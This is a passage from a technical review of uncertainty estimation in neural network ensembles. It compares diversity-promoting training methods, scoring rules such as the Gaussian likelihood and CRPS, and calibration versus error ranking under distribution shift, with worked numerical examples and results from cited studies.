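The last test concerns the limits of measuring disagreement. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (Kermode, 2026) used linear models to predict the forces between silicon atoms. Instead of an ensemble, it used a *jackknife*, which measures how much the fitted model changes when one training configuration is left out. One conformal factor sets the scale. Coverage was close to its target on held-out data and on cracks that the training data did not include. The smaller of two models had too little coverage on a screw dislocation, a type of crystal defect also absent from training.

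The method failed on point defects, such as a missing or extra atom, after the surrounding atoms had settled into their lowest-energy positions. Every training example of such a defect was a snapshot from a hot simulation. The resulting bias affected all these examples, so leaving one out did not reveal it. Both models underestimated all four defect energies, the smaller model by 0.9 to 1.7 electronvolts. Deep ensembles likewise fail to reveal errors that all their members share. Kermode estimated the bias from the training labels and added it to the uncertainty, which brought coverage close to nominal. Kermode made this correction after the failure was known, so it still needs a test on new data.

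### The two measures side by side

The table collects the main results from five of the studies. Correlations are Spearman's, between uncertainty and absolute error.

| Study | Nominal coverage | Coverage, familiar data | Coverage, shifted data | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vakhshouri | 90% | 89.9% | 85.3% | AUROC 0.63 for new shapes, 0.86 for interval misses |
| Srivastava and Kassetty, lipophilicity | 90% | 90.5% | 84.1% | Correlation 0.16 |
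| Lawal and colleagues, deep ensemble | 95% | 96% | 60% | Median correlation 0.65 |
| Singh, released simulator | 68% | 16% (one step) | 4.6% (100 steps) | Correlation 0.90 pooled, 0.42 with rollout and step fixed |
| Kumar and colleagues | 90% | 89.2% | 81.4% | Average error rises from 3.1 to 18.3 per second between the lowest and highest quarters by spread |

The coverage figures have different nominal levels, so their shortfalls are not directly comparable. If errors were Gaussian, intervals with 85.3% coverage at a nominal 90% would need to be about 13% wider to reach their nominal level, and intervals with 60% coverage at a nominal 95% would need to be 2.3 times as wide.

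In the plasma study, the coverage column describes constant-width intervals and the ranking column describes the spread, so the study doesn't show that one set of uncertainties had both good coverage and weak novelty ranking. In the other four studies, both columns describe the same uncertainties. Only the first two studies used conformal calibration, which may explain part of the difference in coverage. The severity of the shift may also explain part of it.

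The ranking figures differ even more. The plasma study's AUROC of 0.63 is much closer to random guessing than a correlation of 0.65, since random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a correlation of 0. That AUROC also measures novelty ranking, while the correlations measure error ranking. The molecular and engineering studies rank only shifted inputs. The robot study's 0.90 pools early and late steps, and the second fusion study pools two devices. Pooling can make a ranking look better than it is within either group. The molecular study's low correlation comes from decision trees and may be weak evidence about deep ensembles.

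## Training members to disagree away from the data

Ordinary training rewards each member only for fitting the training data. Their disagreement elsewhere is a by-product of architecture and random initialization, so they can all agree on an input they get wrong. Several training objectives are designed to fix this by pushing the members' predictions apart while they fit the data. If this works, the members should agree only where the data force them to.

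### Rewarding variance at random inputs

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, point out that the members of a small ensemble can agree far from the data by chance. Their method, MOD, samples extra inputs from a distribution $Q$ and rewards the members for disagreeing there. The extra inputs need no labels. If $L_m$ is member $m$'s usual Gaussian loss, training minimises

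$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[L_m]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\bigl[\text{spread}^2(x)\bigr],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reward. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Draw the same number of inputs uniformly from the whole range of possible inputs.
3. Compute the variance of the members' means at those inputs.
4. Update every member so that its training loss falls and that variance rises.

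Jain and colleagues sample uniformly because nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. They measure the mismatch between the distribution of future inputs $P$ and the sampling distribution $Q$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$. In the worst case, all future inputs take the value that $Q$ samples least often. With four equally likely temperature bands, the mismatch is then log 4, or 1.39. If $Q$ gave the coldest band only 10%, it would be log 10, or 2.30. The uniform distribution therefore has the smallest worst-case mismatch. Uniform samples can still look unlike realistic inputs, since an image with uniformly random pixels is static.

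Jain and colleagues scale the targets and predictions to a bounded range because the variance could otherwise grow without limit. The reward for variance is then highest when half of the members predict one end of the range and half predict the other at every input outside the training data. The fit to the training data and the limited flexibility of the networks prevent this, but neither depends on how large the error is at those outside inputs.

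They recommend the largest $\gamma$ that doesn't worsen the loss on held-out data. Those data come from the training distribution, so this check shows when the reward starts to reduce accuracy, but not how widely predictions should spread on unfamiliar inputs. In a one-dimensional demonstration, a $\gamma$ of 10 made the intervals too wide everywhere, although the average prediction stayed accurate on familiar inputs.

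One variant, MOD-R, gives more weight to sampled inputs that are far from the current training batch. Another, MOD-Adv, moves each sampled input one step in the direction that lowers the variance, which concentrates training on places where the members agree too much.

The main test had 38 tasks, each predicting how strongly one protein binds to short DNA sequences. Jain and colleagues trained four-member ensembles on 300 sequences and tested them on the 10% that bind most strongly, which they had kept out of training. The average negative log-likelihood fell from 0.749 for a plain ensemble to 0.715 with MOD, which was better in 26 of the 38 tasks. MOD was better in 20 tasks on sequences made up mostly of G and C. It also slightly improved the loss on familiar sequences, and the calibration curves they show, which compare nominal with actual coverage, moved closer to the ideal.

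The MOD experiments did not measure whether spread ranked inputs by error or novelty. The closest test used the ensemble to repeatedly select new sequences to measure, favoring those with a high sum of predicted binding and spread. MOD ended with better sequences than the plain ensemble in 26 of 38 tasks. This suggests that its spread was informative, but the selections also depended on predicted binding.

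### The choice of outside inputs decides where the spread grows

In the household's ensemble, the members' predictions rise by 0.98 to 1.02 kWh for each degree below 0 °C and by 0.7 to 1.5 kWh for each degree above 25 °C. Suppose the household adds a diversity term with a single outside temperature, $D$ degrees beyond the edge of its records. If $s_m$ is member $m$'s slope on that side and $\bar s$ the average slope, the squared spread at that temperature is $\frac{D^2}{M}\sum_m(s_m-\bar s)^2$. Its derivative with respect to $s_m$ is

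$$\frac{2D^2}{M}(s_m-\bar s).$$

A step in this direction multiplies every member's deviation from the average slope by the same factor, greater than 1, so the slopes spread farther apart. The average slope stays the same, so the ensemble's prediction and its error do too. Nothing changes on the other side of the data.

Suppose training stops once the spread at the chosen temperature reaches 7 kWh. The table compares −10 °C and 35 °C as the outside input, with all values in kWh.

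| Day | Absolute error | Spread, no diversity term | Spread, outside input −10 °C | Spread, outside input 35 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 °C | 22.5 | 0.21 | 10.5 | 0.21 |
| −10 °C | 10 | 0.14 | 7 | 0.14 |
| −5 °C | 2.5 | 0.07 | 3.5 | 0.07 |
| 30 °C | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 35 °C | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 40 °C | 1.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 10.5 |

With −10 °C as the outside input, Spearman's correlation between spread and error rises from −0.54 to 0.94. With 35 °C it stays at −0.54, and the intervals get wider on days with already good predictions. To choose −10 °C, the household would have to know where its errors are large, which is what it wanted to learn from the ensemble.

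Sampling both temperatures equally often doesn't solve the problem. The deviations on both sides then grow by the same factor, so at equal distances from the data the hot-side spread remains 20 times the cold-side spread. If a limit on the outputs stops the growth, the spreads may end up equal and no longer rank the inputs.

### Outside inputs from noise or from real data

Outside inputs can also come from the neighbourhood of the training data. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes a method called DENN, which adds noise to the training inputs and makes the members disagree at the resulting points. It first trains a reference network $g$ on the ordinary data. It then adds a penalty to each member $f_i$ for resembling $g$ at the noisy inputs,

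$$\exp\left(-\frac{(f_i(x)-g(x))^2}{2\delta^2}\right).$$

The penalty is 1 when the two predictions are equal, 0.61 when they differ by $\delta$ and 0.01 when they differ by $3\delta$. It therefore has little effect on a member once its prediction is a few $\delta$ away from the reference, so the user's choice of $\delta$ largely sets the size of the disagreement. The method relies on disagreement at the edge of the data continuing beyond it. The paper uses the method in reinforcement learning to detect conditions that differ from those in training.

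Real data can replace noise. In *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) cite methods that need an unlabelled sample containing unfamiliar inputs. The household could use the temperatures in a forecast for a cold week. Training on these would widen the spread at that week's temperatures, but without electricity readings it would not show how large the errors are. De Mathelin and colleagues object that such a sample may not represent the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later.

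Jain and colleagues mention related methods that train classifiers on artificially generated outliers or examples of other classes, as well as noise-contrastive priors, which control a Bayesian network's output beyond the training data. They say MOD has the advantage of working with any ensemble of networks.

### Repelling the members from each other

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, make the members repel each other directly. They train all members together and update the weights $w_i$ of member $i$ by

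$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\epsilon\left(\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i\mid\text{data})-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_jk(w_i,w_j)}\right),$$

with a small step size $\epsilon$ and a kernel such as $k(w_i,w_j)=\exp(-\|w_i-w_j\|^2/h)$. The first term is ordinary training with a prior on the weights. The kernel is 1 for identical members and close to 0 for distant ones, and subtracting its gradient moves each member away from its neighbours.

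The title's claim comes from treating the members as a sample from some distribution $\rho$ over weights. The aim is to turn $\rho$ into the Bayesian posterior $\pi$ by steadily reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A *Wasserstein gradient flow* is the steepest way to do this when moving probability further costs more. It gives a member at $w$ the velocity

$$\nabla\log\pi(w)-\nabla\log\rho(w).$$

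The first part pulls members towards probable weights, and the second pushes them out of crowded regions. The two cancel everywhere only when $\rho$ equals $\pi$.

For example, suppose a single weight has a Gaussian posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the members' values currently have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior pulls a member at $w$ inwards with velocity $-w/4$, and the repulsion pushes it outwards with velocity $w$. The net velocity is $3w/4$, so the members spread out until their standard deviation reaches 2. Without the repulsion, every member would end up at 0.

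Because $\rho$ is unknown, the kernel term estimates its gradient from the members. D'Angelo and Fortuin note that this estimate is exact only with infinitely many members. Five members in a space of thousands of weights give a very rough estimate. Even the exact posterior can rank unfamiliar inputs wrongly if the prior is wrong, as with the guests and electric cars in the earlier linear example.

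Pushing weights apart may also leave the predictions alike, because two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function, for instance if their hidden units are in a different order. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports a similar problem in ensembles that share everything except their last layer. A penalty kept the last-layer weights distinct, but the differences carried over only partly to the predictions.

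D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried repulsion in *function space*, where the kernel compares the members' predictions on batches of training inputs. Like the weight-space version, this uses no inputs from outside the training data, so it relies on members pushed apart at the training inputs also differing elsewhere. In a one-dimensional regression with a gap between two clusters of data, the function-space version produced wide intervals in the gap that closely matched those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but very accurate way to sample the posterior. The plain ensemble and the weight-space version did not capture the uncertainty there.

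D'Angelo and Fortuin tested novelty ranking on images, with mixed results. When they scored novelty by the entropy of the average prediction, function-space repulsion raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.958 to as much as 0.971 for classifiers trained on pictures of clothing. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.843 to about 0.79 and reduced accuracy by up to 0.8 percentage points. When they scored novelty by disagreement alone, repulsion raised the CIFAR-10 classifiers' AUROC from 0.736 to as much as 0.758, still well below the plain ensemble's 0.843 with entropy.

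### Making the weights as large as the data allow

De Mathelin and colleagues use neither outside inputs nor any interaction between members. Weight decay, a common part of training, keeps weights small. Their method, DARE, makes them large. Each member separately minimises

$$L(\theta)-\lambda\cdot\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^d\log\theta_k^2,$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_d$ are the weights. A control rule sets $\lambda$ after every batch. While the loss is at or below a threshold $\tau$, $\lambda$ is 1 and the weights grow. When the loss rises above $\tau$, $\lambda$ is 0 and the member only fits the data. In their regression experiments, $\tau$ is 1.25 times a plain ensemble's validation loss.

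Weights that the training data rarely use can grow without raising the loss much. If an unfamiliar input then activates them, the members should give very different predictions. De Mathelin and colleagues analyse this for linear models. Let $s_k^2$ be the mean square of input feature $k$ in the training data, $\theta_k^*$ its true weight and $\sigma_k^2$ the variance of that weight across members. They describe training as the problem

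$$\text{maximise }\sum_k\log(\sigma_k^2+\theta_k^{*2})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_ks_k^2\sigma_k^2\le B,$$

where the budget $B$ is the extra loss that the threshold allows. Setting the derivatives equal gives $\sigma_k^2=\max(A/s_k^2-\theta_k^{*2},\,0)$, with $A$ chosen to use up the budget. Features that vary little in training are cheap, so their weights get most of the variance.

Suppose the household's model has two features with true weights of 1. Rescaled temperature has a mean square of 1, and the number of guests, which is usually zero, has a mean square of 0.01. With a budget of 1, the temperature weight has a variance of 0.005 and the guest weight has a variance of 99.5. One guest produces a spread of about 10, while a temperature three times its typical size produces a spread of only 0.2. DARE therefore assumes that unfamiliar inputs will differ from the training data in features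 that varied little there.

The analysis also assumes that the members' weights average to the true ones. Under this assumption, a large ensemble's average prediction has no error at any input, so the theorem can explain where the spread grows but can't show that the spread increases with the error.

### Better likelihood or just wider intervals?

De Mathelin and colleagues compared the three methods on counting vehicles in traffic-camera images. Each ensemble had five members and took features from a pretrained image network as input. The repulsive version applied its repulsion to the members' weights. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) under three shifts, averaged over five runs.

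| | New cameras | Bus blocking the view | Rain on the lens | Familiar cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 6.04 | 3.66 | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| MOD | 6.24 | 3.66 | 2.32 | 1.04 |
| Repulsive ensemble | 5.05 | 3.67 | 2.22 | 1.06 |
| DARE | 3.64 | 2.99 | 2.33 | 1.18 |

MOD did not keep the advantage it had on the DNA tasks. DARE was much better on new cameras and blocked views and had the lowest calibration error under all three shifts, but it did slightly worse on familiar cameras.

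However, multiplying all of the plain ensemble's uncertainties by a single constant could have had much the same effect. Suppose its uncertainties are correct on familiar cameras and equally large on new ones. Its losses of 1.03 on familiar cameras and 6.04 on new ones then imply that the squared errors on new cameras average 11 times the predicted variance. Multiplying every uncertainty by 1.5 adds log 1.5, or 0.41, to the first term of the loss and divides the second by 2.25. The loss becomes 1.16 on familiar cameras and about 3.4 on new ones, compared with 1.18 and 3.64 for DARE. A factor of 1.2 would give 1.06 on familiar cameras and about 4.5 on new ones, compared with 1.06 and 5.05 for the repulsive ensemble.

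This rough calculation shows why a better likelihood under shift is weak evidence of better ranking. Multiplying every interval width by the same factor leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. De Mathelin and colleagues did not include a rescaled plain ensemble or measure error ranking in this experiment.

De Mathelin and colleagues did test novelty ranking in classification, where DARE at first gave negative results. The usual formula for turning logits into probabilities makes large outputs look confident, so DARE's larger weights raised apparent confidence instead of lowering it. Convolutional layers also have fewer weights to enlarge. They therefore switched to a squared-error loss and, for CIFAR-10, put small fully connected networks on top of one pretrained convolutional network.

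With these changes, the AUROC for telling digits from clothing rose from 0.627 for the plain ensemble to 0.974. Most of that gain came from the squared-error loss, since an ensemble trained with it but without DARE reached 0.930. The baseline is also surprisingly low, given that D'Angelo and Fortuin measured 0.958 for a plain ensemble on the same pair of data sets. On CIFAR-10, DARE was better than the plain ensemble at detecting house numbers (0.926 compared with 0.909) but worse at detecting photographs of other everyday classes (0.827 compared with 0.864).

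The same group followed DARE with a related method in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023). The method searches for the most spread-out distribution of weights that still fits the data. It ranked in the top three in every configuration of a benchmark with more than thirty competitors, but that benchmark again measured novelty detection.

### Does forced disagreement cost accuracy?

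An ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the squared spread. *LoMETab* (2026), a paper on ensembles for tabular data, concludes that more diversity reduces the ensemble's error only if it outweighs the rise in the members' own errors. In the household example, raising the spread at −10 °C from 0.14 to 7 kWh raises the squared spread from 0.02 to 49. But the added disagreement comes from making the members worse, which raises their average squared error from 100.02 to 149, so the ensemble's squared error is still 100.

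*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) reports results from nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers. Encouraging diversity helped ensembles of small networks, as older work had found, but often made ensembles of large networks worse. Discouraging diversity was often harmless. A likely reason is that good classifiers are already right about most familiar inputs, so extra disagreement on those inputs can only come from members that are wrong. Abe suggests building ensembles from more powerful members, even if they are less diverse.

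The methods above partly address this. Jain and colleagues argue that earlier penalties rewarded diversity only on the training data, whereas MOD samples the whole input space and keeps $\gamma$ small enough to protect the held-out loss. De Mathelin and colleagues limit the damage with their threshold. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's derivation, the repulsion stops once the members match the posterior, so their method doesn't aim for maximum diversity.

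These replies concern accuracy on familiar data and don't establish that the added disagreement is largest where the errors are largest. The outside inputs have no labels, so none of these objectives can compare disagreement with error there. They all rely on errors being larger where the training data constrain the networks less. That is reasonable on average if the true function is about as variable as the functions the networks can represent. It fails for the household because the data constrain the networks less on hot days, but the true curve bends on cold ones. These objectives also can't make the members disagree more when the household gets a new electric car, because the car doesn't change the members' input.

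### Later tests in physics, astronomy and image classification

Particle physicists have adopted repulsive ensembles, mostly to check or supplement other uncertainty estimates. *Precision calibration of calorimeter signals in the ATLAS experiment* (2024) uses one as an independent check on a Bayesian network. *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024) uses repulsive ensembles of networks that replace slow calculations of particle collisions. Its follow-up, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, reports that the ensembles' uncertainties had been poorly calibrated for some kinds of collision.

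The follow-up varied the strength of the repulsion from 0 to 10 and the size of the training set from 1.2% to 80% of 1.1 million collisions. The strength visibly affected the predicted uncertainties only when the training set was smaller than about 10% of the data. The loss divides the repulsion by the number of training examples, as the Bayesian derivation requires, so it becomes very weak in large data sets. The ensembles' uncertainty revealed a gap in the training data, but so did two methods without repulsion.

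Haußmann and colleagues tested coverage in a small regression problem. A repulsive ensemble and three other methods had close to nominal coverage inside the training range, but all four deviated clearly from nominal when the test included inputs outside that range. In a two-class problem, they compared ten-member ensembles with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.060 for the plain ensemble, 0.057 for the repulsive one and 0.047 for the Monte Carlo method. Repulsion may have brought the ensemble a little closer to the posterior, but the difference between the two ensembles is smaller than the variation between runs.

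The closest thing to a test of error ranking comes from astronomy. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained networks to separate real changes in the sky, such as supernovae, from image artefacts. They checked whether uncertainty was higher for images that should be harder to classify, namely those with a weak signal and those taken long before or after a supernova's peak brightness.

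| | Plain ensemble | Repulsive ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.314 | 0.308 |
| Calibration error | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Correlation of uncertainty with signal strength | −0.290 | −0.271 |
| Correlation of uncertainty with time from peak | 0.221 | 0.198 |

Repulsion made the probabilities slightly better but the ordering slightly worse, because a good uncertainty estimate should have a strongly negative correlation in the third row and a strongly positive one in the fourth. The differences come without error bars, and signal strength and time from peak are only stand-ins for error. The results don't show that repulsion harms the ranking, but they give no sign that it helps.

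Hofman, Damke and colleagues (*probly*, 2026) measured both rankings for DARE and many other methods on CIFAR-10. They measured error ranking with selective prediction, averaging each classifier's accuracy over all rejection rates.

| | Single network | Plain ensemble | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy with rejection | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| AUROC, similar unfamiliar images | 0.872 | 0.901 | 0.879 |
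| AUROC, very different unfamiliar images | 0.912 | 0.928 | 0.914 |

DARE was worse than the plain ensemble on all three measures and barely better than a single network. The first measure also improves with accuracy, so it doesn't isolate error ranking. The test used a convolutional network, a type with which de Mathelin and colleagues had reported difficulties. Its results may not apply to the fully connected regression networks they designed DARE for.

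## Training the uncertainty to match the size and order of errors

Some training objectives, unlike the diversity terms in the previous section, use labelled data to compare a network's predicted uncertainty with its errors. Depending on the loss, they train the uncertainty to match the size of the errors, to rank inputs in the same order as the errors, or both.

### What the Gaussian likelihood rewards

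The Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the standard loss for deep ensembles, rewards predicted variances that match both the size and the order of the errors. It is lowest when the variance at each input equals the average squared error there, and variances that have the right size at every input are also in the right order.

Suppose again that half of the household's days are easy, with an average squared error of 1, and half are hard, with an average of 9. Leaving out the constant term, the average loss is 1.05 with the correct variances and 1.30 with the best constant variance, 5. Reversing the variances, with 9 on easy days and 1 on hard ones, raises the loss to 2.83. The best scalar calibration lowers that only to 1.81, so the likelihood still penalises the wrong order.

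The variance output learns from training errors, which shrink as the network fits its data even if errors on new inputs don't. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) point out another known weakness in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*: examples with low predicted variance dominate the fit. This happens because the loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so an example with a variance of 1 influences the predicted mean nine times as strongly as one with the same error and a variance of 9.

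### What the continuous ranked probability score rewards

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, works directly on a set of predictions $x_1,\dots,x_M$ for a recorded value $y$:

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j=1}^M\sum_{k=1}^M|x_j-x_k|.$$

The first term is the average error of the predictions, and the second lowers the score when they differ. With only one prediction, the score is the absolute error.

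If the household's true use is 31 kWh, the five predictions of 29, 30, 31, 32 and 33 kWh have an error term of 1.2 and a distance term of 0.8, so the CRPS is 0.4 kWh. Five identical predictions of 31 would score 0. If true use is 41 kWh, the varied predictions score 9.2 and the identical ones 10. Disagreement worsens the score by 0.4 kWh when the average prediction is right and improves it by 0.8 kWh when the average is far off. Unlike a diversity term, CRPS rewards disagreement only where the errors are large enough to justify it.

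The likelihood and CRPS are both *proper scoring rules*, which means that no predicted distribution has a lower expected score than the true one. The likelihood penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. For an error of 10 kWh, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 kWh has a negative log-likelihood of 50, and one with a standard deviation of 10 kWh has 2.8, leaving out the constant. The corresponding CRPS values are 9.4 and 6.0 kWh. A few very bad predictions can therefore dominate training much more with the likelihood than with CRPS.

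*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues, 2026) uses CRPS to train networks that replace slow simulations of four physical systems. The eight members of each ensemble are one network run with eight different random noise vectors, not separately trained networks. The paper compares these ensembles with flow-matching models, which gradually turn random noise into a forecast. Both kinds of model have about 80 million parameters and the same training budget. The table gives the average gap between actual and nominal coverage, in percentage points, over nominal levels from 5% to 95%.

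| System | CRPS | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Swirling fluid | 4 | 2 |
| Rising smoke | 12 | 28 |
| Reacting chemicals | 20 | 18 |
| Quantum fluid | 4 | 24 |

CRPS was much better than flow matching on two systems and slightly worse on the other two. Retraining with another random seed changed these gaps by at most two points. Much of the difference came from running flow matching on compressed data to save computation. Without compression, flow matching had comparable coverage but ran far more slowly. Coverage usually got worse for both methods as they predicted 100 steps from their own outputs.

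In some runs, coverage worsened while the loss on held-out data kept falling, so Greenbury and colleagues used the Winkler score to choose which stage of training to keep. This score adds the width of an interval to a penalty for missing the true value. The simulations are almost entirely deterministic, so the members of a perfect network would not disagree. As training errors shrink, CRPS favors closer agreement among the members, just as the likelihood favors smaller variances.

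The test and training simulations used the same parameter ranges, so the only shift came from the networks' own accumulated errors. Greenbury and colleagues measured coverage and compared the average spread with the average error, but they did not measure how well the spread ranked the errors.

### Why squared error on a sampled prediction removes the variance

The robot simulator described earlier, whose spread ranked errors fairly well but was far too small, also predicts a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each member. Its training code draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises the squared error of that sample. Write the sample as $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

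$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-y)^2\bigr]&=(\mu-y)^2+2\sigma(\mu-y)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]\\&=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2.\end{aligned}$$

This is lowest at $\sigma=0$, however large the error $\mu-y$ is. The Gaussian likelihood avoids the problem because a larger variance also reduces the penalty for error. CRPS avoids it through the distance term, but only because that term uses absolute values. With squares in both terms, the distance term would equal $\sigma^2$, and the loss would not depend on $\sigma$.

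Singh confirmed this on artificial data with known noise that varied 25-fold across the inputs. Training with the simulator's loss gave noise estimates that were 22 times too small and did not follow the true noise. Training with the likelihood gave estimates at the right level, with an average ratio of 0.98. In the released simulator, the members' predicted noise at one step was 1,827 times smaller than the error. The developers had taken the low values to mean that the robot's environment had little randomness.

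The problem seems uncommon. Of the 13 public code repositories Singh inspected, ten used the same kind of variance output, and only one offered the option of training on sampled squared error.

### Good order and wrong size in a molecular model

Training with the correct likelihood can also leave the variances too small. To see where the shortfall comes from, recall that the members' average squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the squared spread. It follows that

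$$\text{total variance}-\text{error}^2=\bigl(\text{predicted noise variance}-\text{members' average squared error}\bigr)+2\,\text{spread}^2.$$

If each member's noise estimate matched its own squared error, the total variance would exceed the ensemble's squared error by twice the squared spread. The total can therefore be too small only if the noise estimates are too small, as Tolloso and colleagues point out. In the household's ensemble at −10 °C, the members' average squared error is 100.02 and the squared spread is 0.02. The predicted noise variance is 7, so the total variance is 7.02, compared with a squared error of 100, and almost all of the shortfall is in the noise term.

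Tolloso and colleagues studied this in ten-member ensembles that predict the energies of molecules. The energies come from deterministic calculations, so the labels contain no random noise, and the noise output can only fit the size of the network's own errors on its training data.

They compared training on 5,000 energies from a very accurate, computationally demanding method with *multi-fidelity training*, in which a model first trains on 50,000 energies from a less demanding method and is then fine-tuned on the same 5,000. They tested two shifts. In one, they held out 40% of the molecular formulas. In the other, they trained on the lower-energy half of each molecule's atomic arrangements and tested on those above the 55th percentile.

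Their calibration measure sorts the test inputs into 15 groups by predicted variance. For each group, it takes the gap between the average squared error and the average predicted variance, and divides it by the average predicted variance. It then averages these ratios over the groups. Zero is perfect, and a value above 1 means at least one group is overconfident. The table gives averages over five splits of the data, using the total predicted uncertainty.

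| Test data | Spearman, expensive data only | Spearman, multi-fidelity | Calibration error, expensive data only | Calibration error, multi-fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar molecules | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| New molecules | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Familiar energies | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Higher energies | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 2.97 |

This study measured both error ranking and calibration under shift. Multi-fidelity training improved the ranking on all four test sets but made calibration worse at higher energies. Both kinds of ensemble ranked errors better at higher energies than at familiar ones, even though they underestimated the size of the errors much more there. The ranking may be better partly because errors vary more at higher energies, which raises the highest correlation that any uncertainties could reach.

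Isotonic regression fitted on familiar data did not help at higher energies. With multi-fidelity training, it reduced the calibration error on familiar energies from 0.43 to 0.15 but raised it on higher energies from 2.97 to 8.11. The fitted function stays flat above the largest variance in the calibration set, so it caps the uncertainties where the errors are largest. The Spearman correlation barely changed, from 0.640 to 0.632.

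The noise estimates became less accurate during fine-tuning, falling to between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared errors on unfamiliar inputs, while the ranking improved or levelled off. Tolloso and colleagues think this probably happened because the variance output shrank along with the training errors. The results in the table avoid the worst of this because they come from the point with the lowest held-out loss, only one to three passes through the data after fine-tuning began.

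The better ranking also helped in choosing new training data. Tolloso and colleagues labelled 500 higher-energy arrangements, chosen either by uncertainty or at random. Choosing by uncertainty reduced the later error by a further 2.3 to 2.5 millielectronvolts per atom with multi-fidelity training, and by 0.8 to 1.6 without it. But multi-fidelity training also uses ten times as many molecular arrangements, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the two-stage method from that of more data.

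### Keeping the uncertainty from early in training

Classifiers also tend to become overconfident late in training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that calibration was best at an early stage in both image classifiers and language models, and that later training added little accuracy. Their method uses the early network as a reference:

1. Train normally and freeze a copy of the network at an early stage, chosen on held-out data.
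2. Record the frozen network's class probabilities $p^{\text{early}}$ for every training example.
3. Average the frozen network's internal features within each class, giving more weight to examples for which it assigns the right class a high probability. Turn each example's similarity to these averages into a second set of probabilities, $q$.
4. Train with the usual classification loss $L$ plus penalties for moving away from either set:

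$$L+\alpha\,D(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p)+\beta\,D(q\,\|\,p).$$

Here $p$ is the current prediction and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over training examples. Suppose the frozen network assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The first divergence is 0.15 if training raises the probability of "cat" to 0.9, and 0.78 if training raises that probability to 0.99. The penalty therefore mainly discourages near-certainty on examples that were uncertain early on.

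On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.4 to 0.5 percentage points. Using a later, more accurate network as the reference gave a gap of 2.1 points, so the early uncertainty matters. The method also improved calibration under shift. For a language model fine-tuned on easy science questions, the gap fell from 18.3 to 9.3 points on harder science questions and from 25.4 to 12.5 on common-sense questions.

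Novelty ranking improved much less. The AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 photographs, which are similar but show other classes, rose from 0.874 to 0.892. Xie and colleagues did not measure error ranking under shift. They also left temperature scaling, which fits a single number, out of their main comparisons, so those comparisons don't show how much of the calibration gain it could have achieved alone.

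### Training on pairs

A ranking loss compares two examples at a time and penalises uncertainties that are in the wrong order. Choosing the right order is difficult in classification because a trained network gets nearly all of its training examples right. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, instead count how often the network classifies each example correctly over the whole of training. Their *Correctness Ranking Loss* works as follows:

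1. Whenever example $i$ appears in a training batch, record whether the network classifies it correctly. Let $c_i$ be the share of correct classifications so far.
2. Pair each example in the batch with the next one, and the last with the first.
3. Let $\kappa_i$ be the network's confidence, such as its highest class probability. For a pair with $c_i>c_j$, compute

$$\max\bigl(0,\;(c_i-c_j)-(\kappa_i-\kappa_j)\bigr).$$

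4. Add these values to the ordinary classification loss, multiplied by a chosen weight.

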